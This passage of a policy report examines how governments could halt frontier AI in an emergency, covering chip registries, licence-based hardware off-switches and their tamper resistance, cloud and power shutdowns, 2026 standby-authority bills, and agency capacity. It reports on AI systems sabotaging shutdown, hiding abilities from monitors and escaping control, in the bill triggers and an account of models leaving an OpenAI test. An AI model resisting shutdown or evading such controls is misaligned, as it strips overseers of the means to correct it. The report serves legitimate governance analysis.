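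Congress has since voted to make Selective Service registration automatic. Under the defence act signed in December 2025, the agency will register men from other federal records, starting in December 2026. This should make the list more complete, though the addresses will be only as accurate as those records. The equivalent for chips would be a register that manufacturers fill in at the factory and each chip updates when it connects to a landmark. It would not rely on forms that owners could forget or falsify. Nvidia has most of the technology for this, but the Chip Security Act would not require it for chips that stay in the United States.

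## Chips and data centres that can be restricted on command

With a complete chip registry, a government would know where AI chips are, but it would still need a way to stop them. Officials could cut the electricity or order the companies that run the chips to switch them off. Some researchers also propose making chips that stop working when an authority withholds permission. Such chips exist mostly as designs and would take years to outnumber the ones already in use.

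### Features that would limit computation

The most direct feature is an operating licence, which lets a chip run normally only while it holds a valid authorisation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares the licence to a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of work. Once the chip has done that work, it shuts down or slows until its operator gets a new licence. According to Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an unlicensed chip in a RAND design falls to 1% of its normal performance. That would not completely stop a large operator, since a cluster of 100,000 such chips would still do the work of 1,000 licensed ones.

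Metering counts the operations a chip performs. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but they were meant for debugging, and Ansari considers them the least secure basis for a control. Counting on one chip also reveals little about a large training run. A run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, spread over 10,000 H100s, needs 10²⁰ operations from each chip, or about 28 hours of computing. A cap low enough to prevent that run would interrupt almost any steady use of the chip. The chips would therefore have to identify one another and add up their counts, and somebody would still have to distinguish one forbidden run from many permitted jobs.

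One way to restrict large training runs is to limit the fast connections they use between chips. In RAND's version, chips exchange data at full speed only within a pre-approved group and slowly outside it. One proposal, which grew out of a Commerce Department request for comments, set the outside limit at one gigabyte a second. Ansari found no published analysis of which limit would prevent frontier training without hindering legitimate scientific computing, and rates the feature as speculative when built into chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues include fixed groups in their pause button but doubt the groups' long-term value, because developers are learning to train over slow connections.

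Tamper resistance protects the other features from the chip's owner, who has the hardware and plenty of time to attack it. Tamper-evident hardware shows lasting traces of interference, while tamper-proof hardware prevents interference. Ansari thinks tamper evidence is the right standard for agreements between states, because inspectors can look for the traces. Chips that inspectors can't reach would need to be tamper-proof, which is much harder to achieve.

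### How an operating licence works

The most detailed public design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. It works as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each chip. Each block controls a simple function that the chip cannot do without, such as directing data to the right place.
2. When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero and keeps its function switched off.
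3. Each block generates a long random number, which the chip's owner passes to the licensing authority.
4. If the authority approves, it signs the number with a secret key and returns the result. This signed number is the licence.
5. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuits and, if the two match, adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
6. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the block stops its function and the chip's results become useless until a new licence arrives.

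The random number prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. The public key can only check signatures, so taking a chip apart would reveal nothing that helps to forge licences. An evader would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

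The authority halts chips by no longer renewing their licences, rather than by sending an order to stop, which might not reach a chip that was offline or in an unknown place. A halt therefore takes as long as the remaining allowances last. If a licence covers three days of full-speed work, a busy chip stops within three days of its last renewal, while a chip that is idle half the time lasts six. Nobody could stockpile licensed chips in a warehouse, because switching a chip off clears its allowance.

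Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that owners have time to restore a broken connection or carry in new licences on a storage device. Licences of that length would expire soon enough to interrupt a training run that takes months, but too late for an emergency shutdown. Shorter licences would allow a faster halt but risk more interruptions for honest users.

### The 2024 proposal and the work since

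*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware was up to date and, where the rules required a licence, its licence was current. CNAS noted that governments could have the module installed and leave it unused until they needed it, as they can with a standby authority.

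Many of the parts were already on sale. Similar hardware keeps unauthorised apps off iPhones, and Intel sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. The module still lacked protection against a well-funded owner trying to defeat it. CNAS estimated that leading chip companies could develop this protection in 18 months to four years.

Since then, researchers have mostly produced better designs. The best-known demonstration came before the report. Wired (2024) reported that in November 2023 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and the startup Mithril Security used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model, a narrower task than controlling everything a chip does. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) puts the licence check in a chip's firmware, with the aim of deploying it within a year, ideally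 as an update to chips already sold. Petrie later warned that a sophisticated physical attack on a single point could defeat this version, and so proposed the thousands of separate blocks.

ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a three-part study of a more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie and three colleagues, 2025) describes a second chip, the guarantee processor, that sits beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure. If anyone interferes with the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys and can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. The guarantee processor could enforce more detailed rules than switching the chip on or off, and many devices could coordinate their checks, which would help with counting operations across a cluster. *Technical Options for Flexible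 Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers retrofitting hardware to existing accelerators. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much performance is lost when all of a chip's data passes through a second processor.

In April 2026 Ansari still classed metering and built-in off-switches as ideas without working prototypes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) is more optimistic about existing secure hardware, which can already protect smaller models, but finds that protecting frontier-scale models will require further work on the chips. In September, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* revisited the CNAS proposal and reported that existing versions of the technology still needed hardening.

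### Replacing the chips already in use

Before a built-in feature is widespread, companies must design it and manufacture chips that carry it, and those chips must come to make up most of the stock. Ansari cites an estimate of four years for wide enough deployment, on top of the 18 months to four years of development. If companies started now, the feature would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

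The waiting time depends on how fast the stock of chips grows, as with a register that covers only new chips. If the stock doubles every year and every new chip carries the feature, half the stock will have it after one year and 87.5% after three. Growth is currently faster than that. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, the total stock will grow at about the same rate, because recent chips make up most of it.

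| Years after restricted chips start shipping | Share with the feature if the stock doubles yearly | Share if the stock grows 2.5-fold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 84% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 94% |
| 4 | 94% | 97% |

Yet the old, unrestricted chips would still exist. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the chips sold by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would bring that to 50 million today, enough for 500 clusters of 100,000. If the first restricted chips shipped 18 months from now, the unrestricted stock would by then equal nearly 200 million H100s. Fast growth would quickly raise the restricted share after that, but it also means that each year of delay adds more unrestricted chips.

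The table is optimistic because it assumes that manufacturers stop selling unrestricted chips on the day the restricted ones appear. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that Nvidia's older generations have typically fallen below half of its total computing power only about four years after their introduction. Slower growth would also delay replacement. If the stock grew 1.5-fold a year, only a third of it would have the feature after one year, and a moratorium on chip production would leave the old chips in the majority indefinitely.

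A firmware update for existing chips would avoid much of the wait. But owners hiding chips would not install it, so it would mainly be installed by cooperative owners, who would obey an ordinary order anyway.

### Stopping existing chips

A government could order cloud companies to stop serving a developer. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. Epoch AI also found that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Cloud companies already suspend customers' accounts in the normal course of business. Such an order would give the government a second way to act if a developer refused to stop or lost control of its systems. Because the largest developers rent from several suppliers, officials would have to send orders to all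 of a developer's suppliers at once. The orders would not cover chips that developers own, and a customer could move its work to a provider abroad.

An order naming one developer would also cut off that developer's customers, unless the cloud company could separate training from inference. A ban on all AI work would do much more damage. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest went to other companies' language models, recommendation systems, and models for biology and robotics, among other uses.

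Officials may struggle to stop a data centre by cutting its power. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do so both quickly and lawfully. They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify, and that the realistic route, if companies do not act voluntarily, is through the courts. In two recent events, data centres kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, reported that a US order in October 2026 let an electricity distributor direct large customers to switch to backup power. That protects the grid but leaves the computers running. To stop the computers, officials would have to shut down the generators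 and batteries too, which would also stop any ordinary websites and business software in the building.

In a supervised shutdown, the operator's staff switch off the machines while inspectors watch, and the inspectors then seal them. The seals would reveal a restart but not prevent one, and electricity meters could confirm that the site's consumption stayed low. A site with 100,000 chips holds about 12,500 eight-chip servers, so inspectors would probably seal rooms or power feeds instead of individual machines. This method disrupts useful work the least, because the operator can leave other rooms running, but it requires trained inspectors and access to the site.

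The table compares the options. The delays are rough estimates that assume the government already has the legal power.

| Means | Delay after the decision | Reach among existing chips | Useful services it would also stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to renew operating licences | Days, until allowances run out | None without a retrofit or firmware update | Everything on the affected chips |
| Cloud order against one developer | Hours | Rented chips | That developer's products |
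| Cloud order against all AI work | Hours to days | Rented chips | AI services unrelated to frontier development |
| Cutting grid and backup power | Hours to days | Any site that officials can find | Everything else in the building |
| Supervised shutdown under seal | Days to weeks | Any site that inspectors can enter | Only what runs in the sealed area |

### Objections to a built-in off-switch

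Nvidia, which would have to build the feature into its chips, opposes it. In 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that such controls would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia compares them to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, and points out that its chips are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. It also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption chip with built-in official access. Researchers found basic flaws in it.

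Some of Nvidia's objections do not apply to operating licences. Its post is mainly about secret controls that work without the owner's consent, while the licence designs are public and the owner takes part in every renewal. CNAS would apply them mainly to data-centre chips, so a medical scanner with its own chip would be unaffected. But the owner could not opt out, so Nvidia's comparison with the car is fair on this point. CNAS (2024) cites Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks, as an example of a good built-in control, but it mostly protects the device's owner, whereas an operating licence lets someone else overrule the owner.

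A thief who copied the authority's secret key could license any number of chips, and an attacker who destroyed every copy could disable all of them. Petrie proposes backups in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several parties must approve each licence. If any three of five key-holders could approve a licence, a thief would need to compromise three of them, and licensing could continue if two were lost. *Resourced Authority* (2026) also describes building a maximum into the chip that no licence can exceed, which would limit what a stolen key could unlock. It stresses that whoever holds the signing key holds the real authority, so a legislature would need to decide who keeps it before the first chip shipped. These measures reduce the risk but do not remove it, and no one has tested them on a national stock of AI chips.

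Foreign buyers might distrust even a secure switch if another government held the key. In 2025 China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip, which the United States had just allowed it to sell again, contained a back door. Nvidia denied it, PC Gamer reported. If the denial is true, leaving out a switch does not guarantee trust, while adding one would confirm the suspicion and give Chinese buyers another reason to choose domestic chips.

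Allies have similar worries. After the June order against Anthropic, Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres*, called the American off-switch an investment risk for Canadian provinces hoping to attract data centres. Ansari considers this concentration of power, rather than any technical problem, the main objection to disabling chips remotely. Sharing the keys among several governments could ease the concern, but no one has designed a way to do this in detail.

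CNAS argues that built-in controls could instead help exports, because Washington could restrict particular uses and users without banning sales to whole countries. That would appeal to buyers who cannot get the chips at all, but not to allies who can already buy them freely. The United States could also require the controls only in chips for its own market, since about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up there, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But the controls would add little at home, because a few cloud companies could carry out government orders within hours. They would add more for chips that are hidden or abroad, though their use abroad would depend most on foreign buyers' trust.

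## Legal powers written before the emergency

An official needs legal authority to order a cloud company to cut off a developer or to refuse to renew a chip's operating licence. If no law grants that authority, the time needed to pass one adds to the control's lead time. If the official relies on a statute written for another purpose, a judge may suspend the decision. A legislature can avoid both problems by enacting a standby authority in advance.

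### The parts of a standby authority

The hardest part of a standby authority to write is usually its trigger, the condition that brings it into use. The law also has to name who declares that the condition has arisen and gives the orders, and to list the permitted acts. It should set a period after which orders lapse unless renewed. It should provide for review and specify whether an order stays in force while a court considers it. The power also needs funding, because officials have to hire and train people before the emergency as well as during it.

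A government can seem to have a standby authority when it has something weaker. An old power stretched to cover a new use, as export controls were in June 2026, can work quickly but may not survive a lawsuit. A draft bill is weaker still, because it saves drafting time but the legislature must still pass it.

An executive order can take effect at once, but the next president can cancel it just as quickly. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations. He also required anyone with a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100 chips, to report its location and total computing power. Officials would have learned from these reports where to act if they needed to stop a training run. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports in September 2024, but had not finished it when President Trump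 revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office.

Trump later returned to some of what he had cancelled. In May 2026, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that he was quietly reviving government review of powerful models before release, a Biden-era idea that his officials had mocked. In September he issued an executive order and reached an accord with the industry, while his vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Trump's successor could cancel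 all of these measures on the first day in office.

### Powers that could reach AI now

Congress has not agreed on a federal framework for AI, so companies are subject to state laws and general-purpose statutes, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes. Export control law is the only federal law officials have used to take a model off the market. It does not cover training a model in the United States unless a foreign person gets access to the technology.

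The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president allocate materials and facilities, collect information about industry (the basis for Biden's reporting rule), and require domestic companies to put defence contracts first. In principle a president could take scarce AI chips away from a training run by allocating them to defence work. To control the general civilian market in a material, however, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. A president who wanted the chips to stand idle would struggle to make that finding, because Congress designed the act to get things made. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it for the opposite purpose, to make Anthropic supply its model on military terms. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it every few years.

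The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives the president standby powers. After declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the president may block or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreigner has an interest. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. A president could use the act to stop an American cloud company from serving a foreign developer. Using it to stop an American developer would require a foreign interest, such as a foreign investor's stake. The act also exempts information and informational materials, and federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020.

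In February 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed the act further, holding by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the president's power to "regulate" imports did not include the power to impose tariffs. The ruling did not affect the power to block transactions. But it suggests that the Court may reject other attempts to find a large new power in a general word, and an order halting AI development would depend on a very broad reading of the 1977 act.

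The European Union has gone further than the United States by creating a power specifically for AI models. Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, so the power to seek a withdrawal is only four months old. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

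The standard for using this power is vague. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that neither the act nor its guidance specifies how far a company must reduce a risk, so a provider asked to withdraw a model could dispute whether it had fallen short. The Commission can remove a model only from the European market. It could not stop an American company from training the next one in Texas, and a company could leave Europe and continue operating elsewhere.

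### The bills of 2026

The bill that most resembles a standby authority is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It covers AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, at market cloud prices. Companies that offer such systems to others would have to keep the ability to stop inference, cut off users and shut the system down. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a supporter quoted by Roll Call, said that no current law guarantees they can do so.

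The Secretary of Homeland Security could give orders after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would act through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill defines four kinds of incident:

- a system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down, or somebody else interferes with that instruction
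- unintended conduct by a system kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- a system conceals an ability, intention or action from the mechanisms that monitor it or shut it down
- a system escapes control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Three of these need no injury or damage, so officials would not have to wait for a disaster. But the bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing, where developers are most likely to catch a model hiding an ability or resisting shutdown. The exclusion has a sensible reason, since companies might test less if a bad result could shut down their product, but it means the best early evidence could not trigger an order.

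The exclusion might even cover the incident that made the bill newsworthy. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the July breach of Hugging Face began inside an OpenAI test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could reply that the test ended when the models left their controlled environment. The bill would also have helped little in June, because Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak by testing, and officials had not publicly identified any harm from it.

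The bill may also fail to cover new models. It applies only to companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If "the technology" means one particular system, a model released this June earned nothing in 2025 and would not be covered until 2027 at the earliest. The Secretary would have to update the definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and could close the gap then. An unreleased model or a training run would be harder to cover, because the bill deals with systems that companies offer to others, and the listed acts do not include stopping training.

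Companies would have much better means of review than Anthropic had in June. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request would count as refused if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day, though only after a hearing. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, and officials would check its compliance through audits, system data or visits.

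The bill sets no end date for an order and no criteria for lifting one, the same fault lawyers found in the withdrawal of the June controls. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, so CISA might learn of one two weeks late. The agency would then need specialists to judge whether a model had concealed its intentions, but the bill provides no funding.

Anthropic has proposed a stricter test. Its June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for government authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. Quartz (2026) reports that it named four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. The bill Anthropic later circulated in Congress, published by Politico on 16 October, has a narrower trigger. As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after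 a safety backlash*, the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Accelerated AI research, the fourth risk in the June framework, would not justify an order.

The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court before it could block a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one. If that rule extended to export controls, Commerce could not repeat the June order without first persuading a judge. It would probably have lost such a case in June, because the public evidence showed a jailbreak that added little to what rival models could do.

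Federal judges can grant temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes before the other side has replied. Proof is a harder problem than speed, because an agency that suspects a model is dangerous but has barely tested it may be unable to show that catastrophe is imminent. Critics raised this problem and also complained that the outside evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that the evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic called a clause that would override some state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The company had good reason after June to want a judge involved, but the bill would also regulate it.

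In July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would let the Commerce Department suspend or restrict a model on its own written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", CFO Dive reports. The power would cover development as well as deployment. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill's definition of a reportable safety incident is broader than its test for suspending or restricting a model. Companies would have to report stolen weights, for example, even if no harm followed. The bill would also create a public register of large frontier developers, so officials would know which companies to contact.

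*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two newer proposals as of 4 December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI limit how fast developers increase their models' abilities. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the Secretary could halt a model but would have no evaluators inside the companies to identify which one to halt.

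Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Semafor reported that Sanders was planning his bill as a stricter alternative to a bipartisan one taking shape in the Senate. A pause written directly into law is meant for immediate use, so it does not need a trigger. Its supporters have to convince Congress of the danger before the vote, while supporters of a standby authority only have to convince it that the danger might arise.

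| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What the order could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already occurred, outside testing | Homeland Security Secretary | Models that companies offer to others |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk above a set level of harm | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Release or use of a model |
| FRONTIER Act | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Department | Development or deployment |
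| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Emergency, or failure to meet safety standards | Commerce Secretary | Internal or external deployment, and some research |
| MONITOR Act | None, since every release needs approval | New Commerce regulator | Release of a model |
| Sanders and Casar plan | None, since the pause is the law itself | Congress | AI development generally |

None of these proposals had become law by early December. In mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-ranking post, wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January. Bills not passed by then lapse and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control the House, which improves these bills'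 prospects there, but the president, who opposes licensing, can still veto them.

### What the states require

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers mainly by making them publish safety frameworks, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law also starts in 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

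The reports could supply evidence for a federal order if the states passed them on quickly. But Just Security notes that regulators in California and New York cannot halt a model's deployment. California's legislature passed a stronger bill in 2024, SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in a shutdown capability, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The first version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding duties on incident reports and audits. Trahan's November revision would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does.

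### Petrol coupons without a rationing law

The United States once had most of the materials it needed to ration petrol, but no legal power to use them. During the oil embargo of 1973–74, the government printed about 4.8 billion ration coupons. The embargo ended before anyone used them, and the government stored them at an army depot in Colorado.

Under the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of December 1975, the president had to prepare a standby rationing plan, and both houses of Congress had to approve it before it became available. President Carter sent a plan to Congress on 1 March 1979, when the Iranian revolution had already disrupted oil supplies. The Senate approved it by 58 votes to 39 on 9 May. The House rejected it the next day by 246 to 159, the same month long queues formed at Californian petrol stations. Some members thought a fixed allowance for each vehicle was unfair to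 districts where people drove long distances.

Congress had left the most divisive question, who would get how much petrol, until a shortage had begun and every member could see which constituents would lose. In November 1979 it reversed the default, so that a new plan would stand unless Congress passed a resolution against it. Carter's second plan survived on those terms in July 1980. But Congress also restricted its use to severe shortages, of around 20% for at least a month. The 1979 shortage was much smaller, so the government could not have used the plan in the crisis that led to it. Drafters of AI bills face the same danger when they set a trigger at $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties, because a disaster they did not foresee may not meet it.

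The option to ration gasoline then became harder to use. In 1982 President Reagan vetoed a bill to restore standby powers over petroleum, and in 1984 the government destroyed the ration coupons.

### Emergency authorisation of medicines

The Project BioShield Act of 2004 let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise an unapproved medicine, vaccine or test during an emergency. The health secretary first declares that circumstances justify emergency use, and the FDA then judges each product. It must reasonably believe that the product may be effective and that the likely benefits outweigh the risks, a lower standard than for full approval. Congress also provided $5.6 billion over ten years to buy medicines against biological and other attacks, which gave developers a reason to have products ready.

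On 4 February 2020, five weeks after China reported the first cluster of what became Covid-19, the health secretary made the necessary determination and the FDA authorised a coronavirus test. Neither step needed permission from Congress. The FDA had already used this emergency power for an anthrax vaccine in 2005 and for drugs and tests in the 2009 flu pandemic, and Congress had amended the law in 2013.

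The emergency power also delayed testing. In normal times, hospital laboratories could use tests of their own design without FDA clearance. Once the government declared the emergency, the FDA expected them to obtain an authorisation first, just as faults appeared in the government's own test kits. The agency relaxed that policy on 29 February, after more than three weeks in which the country had few working tests. It took longer to correct another decision. It authorised hydroxychloroquine for some Covid-19 patients on 28 March and revoked the authorisation on 15 June, when the evidence suggested that the drug was unlikely to work.

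This is the most successful of the three cases, but also the least like an AI halt. Emergency authorisation lets willing companies sell a product, whereas an order to stop a model restricts a company that may fight it in court. The separation of the two decisions would transfer best to AI. A president could declare an AI emergency, while a technical agency decided which models it covered and lifted the restriction on each as the evidence changed.

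### Britain's Coronavirus Act

Britain had no standby authority, but it had the next best thing, a draft bill. After a 2016 exercise that simulated a severe flu pandemic, officials began to draft legislation for such a pandemic, but no government put it before Parliament. In March 2020 they adapted the draft into the Coronavirus Bill, which was more than 300 pages long. Ministers introduced the bill on 19 March, the House of Commons passed it through all its stages on 23 March, and it became law on 25 March.

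Politics contributed as much to that speed as the draft did. The government had a large majority, the opposition supported the bill, and the epidemic was plain to everyone. Members of Parliament could hardly have examined 300 pages in one sitting, so they relied on time limits instead. Most of the temporary powers would expire after two years, and the Commons would vote every six months on whether to keep them. An American bill would need the agreement of both chambers of Congress and the president, and even after the attacks of 2001, the PATRIOT Act took a little over six weeks to pass.

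Ministers already had a general standby authority in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 and chose not to use it. Parliament must approve regulations made under the act within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days. Ministers argued that the act was for emergencies that left no time to legislate. So a government with a choice of powers can pass over the one with the strictest safeguards. This is a reason to write an AI standby authority so that officials cannot use a looser statute instead.

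Ministers imposed the lockdown in England under a public health law of 1984, not the new Coronavirus Act, because the older law already let them restrict gatherings and movement. The new act had a separate power over people who might be infectious, and the police confused the two. In May 2020 the Crown Prosecution Service, which handles most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, reviewed the first 44 charges under the act and found that every one was wrong. Police officers had received a long and unfamiliar law just as they had to enforce it. A practice run with the draft might have exposed the confusion in time to fix it.

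## Agencies that can act: staff, evidence and rehearsal

English police misapplied the Coronavirus Act partly because they first encountered it when they had to enforce it. Officials who had to stop an AI model would be dealing with a more technical subject, possibly with only a day or two to act. They would need to receive a warning, judge it, choose a measure, deliver the order, check that the company had obeyed, and decide when to lift the restriction. Each step needs different people and equipment. The last column shows the position in the United States in early December 2026.

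| Step | People | Access and facilities | US position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive a warning | Duty officers who can tell a serious report from a routine one | A known contact point with secure lines | Only state laws require AI companies to report incidents |
| Judge it | Engineers, and specialists in cyberattacks or biology | The model without its safeguards, isolated computers, rooms cleared for secret material | CAISI and the intelligence agencies test models by agreement |
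| Choose a measure | Lawyers, and officials who know how companies run models | A list of prepared measures and their side effects | No published list |
| Deliver the order | An official with legal authority, and an engineer to answer questions | Contacts at each company who can act at night | Export control letters of doubtful reach |
| Check compliance | Inspectors who can read system logs | Company systems and data centres | No standing inspectorate |
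| Lift the restriction | Testers, and a reviewer who did not make the original decision | The corrected model and written criteria | No published criteria |

Judging the warning takes the most preparation. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a tester who sees only the public version cannot tell whether a model is unable to help with an attack or is only refusing to. The tester also needs computers that the model can't escape from. The July breach of Hugging Face's servers began inside an OpenAI test, so a government laboratory with poor isolation could itself cause an emergency.

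### The bodies that would do the work

CAISI is the US government's main centre of expertise on frontier models. ExecutiveGov reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, often on versions with reduced or removed safeguards. That total includes models already on sale, so the number of pre-release tests is smaller. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, adding to existing ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. All of these agreements are voluntary.

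The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence because President Trump told agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The Institute for Progress puts CAISI's 2026 budget at about $15 million, a third of it from a temporary loan, and estimates that it would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has assigned to it. Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations alone would take $13.7 million. The institute allows about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, so the present budget would pay for about 43 people if CAISI spent nothing on computing.

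| Body | Budget | Staff | Tests frontier models | Can order a company to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | About $15 million | Money for about 40 | Yes, by agreement | No |
| BIS, the export control bureau | About $235 million | Fewer than 600 | No | Yes, through export controls |
| UK AI Security Institute | Almost six times CAISI's | More than three times CAISI's | Yes, by agreement | No |
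| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's | More than 125 in 2025 | Yes, by law | The Commission can, for the EU market |

The British comparison comes from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. BIS's budget also has to cover every other export control, from machine tools to aircraft parts, and the EU AI Office's staff promote AI as well as regulate it. The people in Washington and London who can assess a model have no power to stop it, and BIS, which does have that power, depends on others' assessments.

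CAISI's main trouble in 2026 was a lack of influence. In April the White House removed its new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic models days before the June suspension, but that the results had little effect on the decision. In June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its evaluations. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, called for publication to resume (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). CAISI has since published at least its assessments of Chinese open models, which NIST lists on its website.

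More money is likely, though not as much as the Institute for Progress wants. The president's 2027 budget proposes $27 million, close to what the institute estimates a minimal version of the centre would cost. A House bill would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million. That legal status would matter at least as much as the money, because a later administration could not then abolish the centre by memo.

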